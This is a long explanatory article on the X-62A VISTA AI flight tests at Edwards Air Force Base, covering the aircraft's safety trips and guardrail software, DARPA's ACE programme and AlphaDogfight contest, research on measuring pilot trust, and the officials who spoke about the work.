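# The people behind the X-62A AI flight tests and what they have said in public

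## The aircraft, the organisations and who held which post

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. It operates from Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force Test Pilot School uses it for teaching and research. Machine-learning software first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme started in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research.

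Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from a small group of officers, civilian officials and test pilots who have spoken for it. DARPA's managers funded the software, while the school's pilots had to sit in the aircraft while the software flew it. Two of the group later took senior jobs at EpiSci, one of the companies that wrote the software.

### The aircraft

Only one VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft) exists. It began as an F-16D and first flew in its modified form in April 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. Its simulation computer changes how the jet responds to the stick, so that it handles like another aircraft. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, James Valpiani, who led the school from 2023 to 2025, named a C-17 transport, a Boeing 747 and a Cessna among the aircraft it can mimic. In Edwards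 Air Force Base's *X62A Vista*, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, credits the jet with letting almost a thousand students and staff practise on aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities".

The school already owned an aeroplane suitable for AI, largely because one that simulates aircraft with poor handling needs a dependable way to stop the simulation. The Air Force redesignated the jet from NF-16D to X-62A in June 2021, partway through an upgrade that it finished in 2022. Engineers renewed the simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), the module through which outside software flies the jet. Another upgrade is now in progress. The Edwards test wing expects to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026, its chief spokesman, Chase Kohler, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

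### How an AI agent flies it

In this work, an AI agent is the program that decides how the aircraft should manoeuvre. It does not move the control surfaces directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a piece of control software on the jet in September 2024, and their paper, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describes the path its commands took. SACS, a Lockheed Martin product, sends the software information about the aircraft's state. The software returns a load factor (how many g the aircraft should pull) and a roll rate. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of the control system calculate how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The F-16's original flight control computer stays in place, and Calspan, the company responsible for the simulation system, says its own software runs alongside that computer.

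The system of "safety trips" that protects the jet when experimental software is flying it is much older than the AI work. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged in the 2022 upgrade. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot, who is on board to watch the software. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot for ACE, told the outlet that a trip can be "disconcerting" because the situation still seems to be getting worse for a moment.

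Gray also called the agents "completely unproven robots" and, in the same interview, rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The remarks are consistent because the safety trips do not depend on the agent. His rating covers the danger to the aircraft and the people in it, and would be the same if the agent fought badly. Valpiani made the same point to Prince when he described the X-62A as a place for immature software that "may perform poorly".

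Safety pilots on board can disengage the AI independently, without waiting for an automatic trip, as Kohler (2024) noted in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard study of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an autonomous wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, also considers test aircraft that have both automatic trips and a human safety pilot.

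A trip takes the experimental software out of control, so engineers have also tried to keep the aircraft from reaching a limit at all. Guardrails, the software that Singletary and colleagues flew, does this by adjusting commands on their way to SACS. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn. From the prediction it computes a margin, *h*, which is roughly the closest the aircraft would come to any limit during the turn. It then blends two commands:

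command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−β*h*) for *h* ≥ 0

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over. The constant β sets how late that happens. The method is simpler for limits on g, where the software cuts any request back to the permitted range.

Over five flights and fourteen test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g, altitude and area. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In the g test, the measured load went outside the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g because the aircraft lags slightly behind its commands. Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen points as successes, which is fair if the g limits allow small overshoots and less fair if they are strict. The trials are evidence about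 the filter and only indirectly about AI, since a person supplied the commands. They took place a year after the ACE dogfights.

### Rules-based autonomy and machine learning

Autopilots have flown aircraft since the 1910s. Valpiani calls this kind of automation rules-based, meaning that experts write instructions and the machine follows them. His example is driving. Cruise control set to 30 mph holds that speed until the driver stops it, and a programmer can write down everything it needs to do. Nobody could write a comparable list for driving through New York traffic, where people step off kerbs and bicycles leave their lanes, and a dogfight is more like that traffic than like cruise control. Machine learning does not need such a list. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a program until it performs well across many examples or practice runs. In ACE, most of that practice took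 place in simulation.

The drawback is that nobody can read the resulting program as they could read a list of rules. Valpiani told Prince that people find learned algorithms hard to scrutinise, and that one might do the same task twice with completely different results. Strictly, a trained network whose weights no longer change gives the same output for exactly the same input, unless its designers built in randomness. But no two flights provide exactly the same input, and a small difference at the start of a dogfight can grow into a large one, so the practical difficulty for a tester is much as he describes.

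This is the background to the long-standing bar on machine learning in flight-critical systems, whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Kohler attributes the bar to "high risk and lack of independent control" but doesn't cite a particular regulation. On the X-62A, the trips and the safety pilot supply the independent control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) argues that until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers, the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term is "run time assurance", in which a separate monitor watches the controller's output and overrides it when necessary.

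Such monitors are already in service. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s, which contains no machine learning, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up when it predicts a crash. The learned controller was new in December 2022, but people at Edwards were already familiar with the idea of surrounding a controller with an independent check.

### Who does what

DARPA funded and managed ACE. According to the agency's programme summary, *ACE*, the purpose is to increase trust in combat autonomy, using dogfighting as the problem. In the summary's division of labour, a human may decide the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. DARPA's later programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), moves on to combat between several aircraft at longer range.

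Hatch and Kozaitis state in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the school's research division manages the X-62A programme overall. Calspan and Lockheed Martin help to operate the aircraft. David Vanhoy, the school's technical director, said in Hatch's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (2023) that the Air Force gave the school no extra people when it made VISTA an X-plane. Chris Cotting, then director of research, was also chief engineer and lead programme manager, and he worked on the contracts and looked for future customers.

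A third body, the Air Force Research Laboratory, flew its own agents under the Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme. The laboratory reports that in the December 2022 flights, AACO's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors, while ACE's agents practised close-in dogfighting. Engineers could swap one set of agents for the other in minutes. More than one AI program has therefore flown the X-62A, and a result from one set of agents may not apply to the other.

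Contractors wrote much of the software. Kohler lists Calspan, Cubic, EpiSci, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI as ACE's industrial partners, and Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as its academic partners. Agents from four companies operated on Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's May 2024 flight, according to Defense One's *Two startups join forces to make self-flying tankers, dogfighting AI, and more* (2024). EpiSci's chief executive, Bo Ryu, told the outlet that his company's agent was the "most trusted and best performing" of the four. He gave no scores, and another firm had just announced that it would buy EpiSci.

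### The Emerging Technologies unit

The Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force (ETCTF), another Edwards unit mentioned in accounts of autonomy testing, does not operate the X-62A. The 412th Test Wing activated it in July 2016 under Maj. Dan Riley to handle projects too small for the wing's existing test forces. Riley put the cost of these projects in the thousands of dollars, and the unit began with small drones. In Thuloweit's *New test force focuses on autonomy*, he said, "We don't necessarily know how to test autonomous systems." He asked whether a drone should pass a test if it surveys the right area by a route nobody predicted, a question that also arises with a learned dogfighting agent.

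On 7 June 2023, Maj. Phillip Woodhull took over from Lt. Col. Adam Brooks, and the unit became an "integrated test force" within the new Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force, which the 416th Flight Test Squadron leads. Edwards Air Force Base announced the change in *Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force Ready for Flight at Edwards* (2023). An updated version of the story, the Air Force Test Center's *Emerging Tech CTF Joins 416th FLTS*, describes the X-62A as the Test Pilot School's platform and as one of the projects the unit regularly collaborates with.

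The unit has since changed its name again, to the Experimental Test Force. It helped the company Hermeus fly a remotely piloted aircraft in May 2025, as Kohler reported in *Collaboration between Hermeus and Edwards reflects Experimental Test Force investment in partnerships*. Small drones remain a large part of its work. Maj. Christopher Vorgert commanded it in January 2026, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

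### The speakers and their posts

Dan Javorsek, a test pilot with a doctorate in physics, led ACE in its first years. He managed programmes at DARPA from July 2018 to March 2021, then took command of a unit that tests fighters for operational use (Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, *Colonel Dan Javorsek*, 2023). After the Air Force he became president and chief technology officer of EpiSci, according to Scientific Systems' *Dan "Animal" Javorsek*. He is now chief strategy officer at Scientific Systems, another defence company, and sits on the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

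Cotting followed a similar path. He left the school in 2023, became EpiSci's vice president of engineering, and joined DARPA as a programme manager in February 2026, according to DARPA's *Chris "Doc" Cotting*. The people best placed to explain ACE have therefore also had a commercial interest in its reputation, though Javorsek made his statements as programme manager before he had one. Such moves are neither improper nor rare in defence research.

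Ryan Hefron ran ACE during the flights. Before joining DARPA in July 2021, he had taught at the Test Pilot School and been deputy manager of the laboratory's AACO programme (DARPA, *Ryan Hefron*). Gray was already the school's chief test pilot in 2017 (Thuloweit, *Chief test pilot wins AIAA Chanute Flight Test Award*), so he had known the aircraft for years before any AI agent flew it.

Official sources conflict on when Valpiani left DARPA. According to his U.S. Air Force biography, *Brigadier General James M. Valpiani*, he left in March 2026 to become Dean of the Faculty at the Air Force Academy. But DARPA (2026) still called him a programme manager on 16 July and said he would finish later that month. He may have held both posts in between. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland succeeds him on AIR.

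Col. Maryann Karlen is now the school's commandant and Lt. Col. Joshua Strafaccia is its dean of faculty for research, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an account of the April 2026 tests. A photo caption in DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) identifies Rachel Kinard as director of research.

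The last column of the table is blank where no reliable source gives a later post.

| Person | Post | Years in post | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Javorsek | DARPA programme manager; led ACE | July 2018–March 2021 | Commander of an operational test unit; president and chief technology officer, EpiSci; chief strategy officer, Scientific Systems |
| Ryan Hefron | DARPA programme manager; led ACE | July 2021 to at least April 2024 | |
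| Bill Gray | Chief test pilot, Test Pilot School | By April 2017 to at least April 2024 | |
| Chris Cotting | Director of research, Test Pilot School | About 2020–2023 | Vice president of engineering, EpiSci; DARPA programme manager from February 2026 |
| James Valpiani | Commandant, Test Pilot School | July 2023–June 2025 | DARPA programme manager from July 2025; Dean of the Faculty, Air Force Academy, from March 2026 |
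| Frank Kendall | Secretary of the Air Force | 2021–2025 | |
| Maryann Karlen | Commandant, Test Pilot School | In post August 2026 | |
| Joshua Strafaccia | Dean of faculty for research, Test Pilot School | In post August 2026 | |
| Patrick Highland | DARPA programme manager for AIR | From July 2026 | |
| Dan Riley | Director, ETCTF | From July 2016 | |
| Adam Brooks | Commander, ETCTF | Until June 2023 | |
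| Phillip Woodhull | Commander, ETCTF and the integrated test force that replaced it | From June 2023 | |

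## Dan Javorsek on measuring and earning trust, 2019 to 2022

Javorsek expected fighter pilots to spend less time flying and more time directing groups of uncrewed aircraft. He thought they could not command machines they did not trust. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which announced ACE, he described a future in which software does the "split-second maneuvering" of a close fight while the pilot runs the wider battle.

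DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but chose to start with them partly because of their role in training. New fighter pilots learn dogfighting soon after they can take off, navigate and land, and it helps them build skill and trust. It also suits machine learning, because a dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what either aircraft can do. Javorsek said the scenarios would become harder only once pilots trusted the algorithms to handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". He planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft.

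ACE's formal announcement promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a pilot who relies too heavily on a poor system needs to trust it less. Javorsek's favourite comparison was with riding a horse. In Nextgov's *Machine Beat Man in DARPA’s AlphaDogfight Trials. Now What?*, he said that people new to horses often treat them as biological motorcycles, when a rider is working with another mind. The comparison fits an agent whose reasoning nobody can read, but it fits less well when engineers replace that agent with a new version, which may not deserve the trust a pilot built up with the old one.

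### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before ACE's main work began, DARPA held a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and supplied practice opponents. APL's best opponents came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The newest version fought a pool of its predecessors, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy was added to the pool and training continued.

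Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the contest. According to Breaking Defense (2020), its co-lead, Ben Bell, said that a week before the first trial its agents were "not very good at flying at all". In the August 2020 final, Heron beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won 5–0, mostly with quick, accurate gunfire as the two aircraft met head-on. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the turn.

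The conditions favoured the agent. It had perfect information about the state of the fight, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. APL designed the headset display to give Banger matching information, but unlike the agent, Banger had to read it off the display. Researchers at GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute and one of the losing teams, noted that fighter pilots seldom take head-on shots and don't normally train in virtual reality. They thought the result might have been different under conditions more familiar to pilots.

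Javorsek's first comments were careful. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he said the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres quickly. He added that an agent had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

Seven months later, Javorsek (2021) went further in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of slides for a defence industry conference. He called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an opponent who had it, though he treated the human's place "on the loop", or how a person should supervise the machine, as open to debate. AlphaDogfight did not test his claim about AI assistance, because no AI-assisted pilot took part.

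A project called Death Claw offers more direct evidence. It automated the last part of aiming a gun, and the Test Pilot School flew it on VISTA in November 2017. Javorsek later reported "substantial performance improvements" and unanimous praise from pilots, but he gave no figures. Death Claw also only helped with aiming, which is a much smaller task than the fighting an agent would do by itself.

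Javorsek was more cautious about moving from simulation to real aircraft. In Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, he said earlier efforts had been "brittle" in that transition because an algorithm can come to depend on quirks of the simulator. By then the teams had also run simulated fights of two friendly F-16s against one enemy, with missiles as well as guns. He valued these because they showed whether an agent would hold its fire when a friendly aircraft was in the way.

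### The L-29 experiments

A 5–0 win does little to predict whether a pilot will let an agent fight without intervening. ACE studied this using L-29s, two-seat jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. SoarTech, which had also competed in AlphaDogfight, led the first phase of the trust research, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

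The evaluation pilot sat in the back seat and worked on a battle management task while the jet manoeuvred. An AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out, so to the evaluation pilot the AI appeared to be flying. Javorsek told Aerospace Testing International that a major measure was "time per disengagement", his equivalent of the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars record. Researchers also tracked the evaluation pilot's head and eyes, and compared the time spent looking outside to check on the autonomy with the time spent on the task. Other sensors recorded the pilot's physiological responses.

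The reasoning is that a pilot who trusts the autonomy will get on with the other task. But a glance outside could also be good supervision, and a pilot who never looks up may be trusting too much. Highland, Schnell and colleagues ran the experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios, and concluded in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* that they could measure objective signs of trust in real time. They had not yet sorted that trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which is necessary to tell whether a pilot's trust is calibrated.

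The safety pilot also complicates the results. Patrick Highland, the lead author, said that when ACE's autonomy is on, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. In the L-29, however, another human in the front seat had the controls, and if the evaluation pilots felt safe, that may have been part of the reason.

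In later work with some ACE funding, Smith and Schnell (2026) tried to direct pilots' attention as well as measure it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* again used live manoeuvres in which autonomous agents only appeared to be in control. With an attention calibration system running, pilots did better at their tasks, reported less mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The extra trust is welcome only if a real agent would be good enough to justify it.

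### The 2022 briefing and the comparison with cars

Javorsek set out his views most fully on 21 September 2022, in a briefing to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil aviation regulator. By then he had left DARPA and was directing operational tests of the F-35. In his slides, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), he asked why aviation had fallen behind cars in automation. Aircraft had an autopilot in 1912, and cars did not get cruise control until 1945. Yet he saw cars approaching level 5 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), while air combat struggled to reach level 3, at which a machine does the job in some conditions but may prompt a human to take over.

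He attributed this to the amount of testing. Car companies kept a human on the loop, released assistance features a few at a time and recorded miles per disengagement. Waymo alone had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and it was one of 36 companies testing in California.

| | Self-driving cars | Air combat autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent moving from level 2 to level 5 | 20 | 0 |
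| Vehicles | Thousands | 1 (VISTA), with two L-39 jet trainers to come |
| Distance or time | Hundreds of millions of miles | "Very few" flight hours |

Javorsek complained that the Air Force was trying to jump straight to full autonomy. On a later slide, he listed its number of test aircraft as "1? 2?". He wanted it to convert all its crewed aircraft so they could test autonomy, and to fly thousands of hours in full squadrons with pilots supervising.

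Javorsek proposed hours per disengagement as the measure, the time flown under autonomy divided by the number of times a human or a safety system takes control. An agent that flies for 40 hours with eight disengagements scores 5. Disengagements are common enough to count, so testers can see progress without waiting for an accident. He gave no score for any aircraft.

However, the score depends on the pilot as well as the software. It falls when a nervous pilot takes over early, and rises when a complacent pilot ignores warning signs or testers use only easy conditions. Javorsek thought the car version of the measure both verified performance and built trust, but a rising score could mean either that the agent is performing better or that the pilot trusts it more. Testers can tell these apart by reviewing each disengagement and working out what the agent would have done next, as car developers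 do.

### The 275-million-mile figure

To illustrate how much testing might be necessary, Javorsek cited 275 million miles as the distance a self-driving car must cover to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The number comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research institute. It is how far a car would have to go without a fatal failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

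If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. They looked for the distance at which a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *F* = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

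The calculation assumes that no fatal crash happens during the test, that each mile carries the same risk independently of the others, and that the test miles resemble ordinary driving. It also treats the human death rate as known exactly and the software as fixed, so strictly, an update that changes the car's behaviour restarts the count. Kalra and Paddock call the result a lower bound. By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

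The formula works just as well with flight hours, though road deaths are a poor measure for a fighter. Showing that a given kind of accident happens less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without one. Five thousand hours without an accident, roughly what Javorsek's "1000s" suggests, would support only a claim of less than one accident in about 1,700 hours. Converting squadrons would therefore give the Air Force far better data on disengagements, but not enough flight hours to prove that a given kind of accident is rare. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about cars and urged developers to find other ways of demonstrating safety. Javorsek also noted that miles alone are not enough.

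### Hybrid agents and the flowchart

The burden of testing an agent depends partly on how engineers build it. ExecutiveGov reported that Javorsek, then a lieutenant colonel, said the difficulty with the new algorithms was that they lacked the explainability people were used to. In 2022 he ranked the types of agent by explainability. A rules-based autopilot, he said, is predictable and never does anything new, while an end-to-end agent, in which one learned system handles the whole task, may discover new tactics but offers very little explanation of them.

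He preferred a hybrid design in which rules quickly choose a tactic based on the latest observations, and reinforcement learning adds behaviour learned by trial and error. A Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with partly random results, evaluates a tactic's long-term effects.

Javorsek argued for the hybrid mainly on the grounds of testing. Engineers can readily verify a system of expert rules, but they have to add rules for each new situation, and the work of designing and testing them grows exponentially. Deep reinforcement learning moves that work into simulated training and leaves verification open-ended. Javorsek called the hybrid the "best of both worlds". But the hybrid still has a learned part that nobody can read, and the interactions between its parts also need testing. AlphaDogfight scored kills but not how well anyone could explain them, so its results do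 not settle the question.

Javorsek also rejected the idea that an aircraft must be predictable before anyone may test it. He compared the P-38, a fighter from the Second World War, with the F-35. The P-38's systems were largely separate, and its departures from prediction followed a bell curve, with large surprises very rare. The F-35's systems are interconnected, so large surprises are more likely and testers cannot simply predict a result and check it. Testers were already flying aircraft of that kind, and he offered them a flowchart for deciding when to go ahead:

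1. Categorise the system's inputs and settings, so that the relevant outputs are clear.
2. Ask whether a model built on physics can predict every output, either exactly or with bell-curve errors. If it can, fly the test and calculate the risk from expected values.
3. If it cannot, the system is complex. Ask whether its outputs can be bounded "with physical certainty". If not, redesign the system or the test until they can.
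4. Once the outputs have bounds, ask whether a rougher model can predict them. If it can, base the risk on the predictions and the bounds together. If it cannot, fly the test anyway and base the risk on the bounds alone.

The last step allows an unpredictable agent to fly if something else limits what it can do to the aircraft. On the X-62A, the safety trips and safety pilot provide those limits. "Physical certainty" is a hard standard for them to meet, because automatic trips depend on sensors and software that can fail.

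### Early boundary tests at Edwards

Engineers at Edwards had already tried this approach on a small scale. On 26–28 February 2019 the ETCTF, the base's emerging technologies unit, flew a hand-launched drone carrying Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), software from Johns Hopkins University. In Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, Capt. Riley Livermore, the unit's autonomy lead, explained that TACE sits between the autonomy and the autopilot. It monitors the autonomy's commands to the autopilot and sends back the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.

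If the drone leaves its airspace, comes too close to another test aircraft or loses contact with the ground, TACE blocks the autonomy's commands and makes the drone circle at a safe location. It can also feed the autonomy simulated conditions, such as a virtual wingman or a loss of GPS. Livermore said this could "stress the autonomous algorithms without jeopardizing the safety of flight". In the tests, the drone turned back as it approached a virtual border and followed a simulated vehicle on the ground. These results are encouraging, but a fast jet leaves much less time to react.

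The unit moved on to faster aircraft. In March 2020 it made five flights with the Renegade, a commercial model jet with a turbine engine and a speed of about 200 knots. The flights supported Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory autonomy project. Capt. Steve DiMaio said in Casem's *ET-CTF completes new test bed flight tests* that the team was taking a "build-up approach", gradually flying the jet in a wider range of conditions and checking the autopilot's settings. The flights therefore tested the aircraft itself, before it was used to study AI. Lt. Col. David Aparicio, the unit's director, valued such inexpensive jets because they lowered the risk of later research.

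Javorsek had planned a similar build-up for ACE. His 2021 slides included a stage with commercial drones between simulation and the L-39, and credited a picture of one drone to the Renegade's manufacturer. After he left, his successor, Hefron, skipped the small-drone stage and went from simulation to the X-62A. Hefron said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

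### After the Air Force

Javorsek later joined EpiSci, which had competed in AlphaDogfight and was one of the four organisations whose agents flew on the X-62A in December 2022. By spring 2024 he was its chief technology officer, according to Defense Daily. He was its president when Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company, bought the firm, according to Applied Intuition's announcement, *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space*.

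Javorsek is now at Scientific Systems. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, published on the Oak Ridge National Laboratory page *Dan Javorsek PhD*, he again compares human–machine teams with partnerships between people and horses or dogs, and gives trust a "critical role". He does not appear to have said in public whether the Air Force took his advice on test aircraft. In 2022 he thought its habit of skipping the human-on-the-loop stage was already "changing". VENOM, which is modifying ordinary F-16s in Florida so that AI agents can fly them, is a step in the direction he wanted, though far short of converting every crewed aircraft.

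## Ryan Hefron, Bill Gray and the first AI flights, 2022 to April 2024

Javorsek had left DARPA by the time ACE's agents flew a full-size jet. Ryan Hefron took over the programme, presented the results and answered reporters' questions. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, had watched the agents from the back seat, and his descriptions are often blunter than Hefron's.

### Twelve flights in December 2022

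The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the X-62A made 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared the flights with AACO, the laboratory's own programme. According to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), AI flew the jet for more than 17 hours. The opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged a turn could not hit another aircraft, but it had to stay inside real airspace boundaries.

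Hefron described the flights in DARPA's February 2023 announcement. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) had supplied ACE's agents, and the team had varied the starting positions and the simulated opponents and weapons. "We didn't run into any major issues," Hefron said, but he added that the agents' results differed in some ways from those in simulation, as he had expected. He didn't say what the differences were or how large.

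Gray remembered the early flights as less smooth. In PBS's *AI in Military Aviation*, which premiered in November 2024 according to Wings Over the Rockies' *Behind the Wings*, he recalled an engineer telling him that the developers in the control room had been "practically in tears". They had thought they were a decade away from seeing their software control an aeroplane, and now it was flying a real jet fighter, "with lots of problems", as Gray put it. The two accounts are compatible if Hefron meant that nothing had endangered the aircraft and Gray meant that the agents flew imperfectly, but in that case Hefron's "no major issues" is little evidence of how well the agents fought.

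Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told the laboratory that the team had proved it could run complex AI test missions that speed up development. The team made 12 flights in 16 days on the only aircraft of its kind, which supports his claim.

### Why simulation was not enough

The X-62A's designers tried to change as little as possible between the simulator and the aircraft. In a DARPA video from April 2024, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Cotting said the team had taken an entire simulator laboratory and "crammed it into an F-16". Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said that agents send commands to the jet as if they were still controlling a simulated model.

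That keeps the agent's side of the exchange the same, but the aircraft may still respond differently from the simulator, and the agent may have learned to depend on the simulator's quirks, as Javorsek had warned. For example, if the simulated jet slows down a little too easily, an agent can learn to approach its target too fast. In the air it then overshoots and ends up in a position it may rarely have seen in training.

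Engineers can foresee some of the differences. Hefron told reporters that the early simulations had no rules to stop an agent from overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. His team added such rules before the live flights. Other differences appeared only in flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how pilots on early test flights noticed that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI, which has a product to sell, reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

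After each flight, engineers used the data to retrain or adjust the software on the ground, then flew it again. Gray called this "growing the AI in the airplane", though the agents did not learn while flying. Copp (2024) quotes him in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* as saying that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". He added that the longer it takes to find out, the longer the wait for a useful system.

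Gray's claim is too strong if taken literally. Before considering its agents ready for live flight, Shield AI expected them to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they began on the attack and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. If simulation had predicted nothing, these thresholds would have been pointless, and the December flights would probably have gone much worse. Gray's claim is more defensible if he meant that a simulator cannot reveal the size of its own errors, so someone has to fly the aircraft and compare the results.

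### The dogfights of September 2023

After a second round of flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks that September flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team approached this in steps, which a speaker in the PBS programme set out:

1. The X-62A manoeuvred alone, to see whether the agent flew as expected.
2. It fought a virtual F-16. The team checked whether the agent obeyed the training rules, including one that keeps aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart.
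3. It shared the sky with a real F-16 and made simple passes, to check that the agent kept its distance and stayed above the minimum altitude.
4. The two aircraft fought from set positions, with the agent starting either as attacker or as defender.
5. They flew at each other head-on and fought from there.

Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said in DARPA's video that in the last stages the team built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to "high-aspect nose-to-nose engagements". She said the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 mph. The PBS speaker puts attack before defence, but Kohler's announcement for the Air Force gives the same order as Karlen. Her order is also more cautious, since a defending agent is mostly trying to get away from the other jet.

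The PBS speaker said the aircraft were approaching each other at 1,200 mph, which would mean about 600 mph each. That is much more plausible for a dogfight than the speeds in two other reports. Defense News (2024) took 1,200 mph to be how fast the jets flew, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two jets cover 2,000 feet in little more than a second. Shield AI says the limits at which a fight had to stop included 1,000 feet of separation and an altitude of 10,000 feet, so the closest pass Karlen described was at twice the minimum separation.

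The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 came before the dogfights, but Kohler, Defense News and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) count the September flights among the 21. None of them gives the number of flights or separate fights against the live F-16.

Over the same period the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Shield AI said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that in one four-week window the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million of the numerical weights in each agent. Crews could also switch between agents in the air.

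### "Who won?"

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights on 17 April 2024, seven months after they took place. Two days later, Hefron and James Valpiani, the school's commandant, briefed reporters, who asked who had won. Hefron replied that the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". He said the purpose was to show that his team could safely test AI agents in air combat. Officials withheld the win–loss record for "national security reasons".

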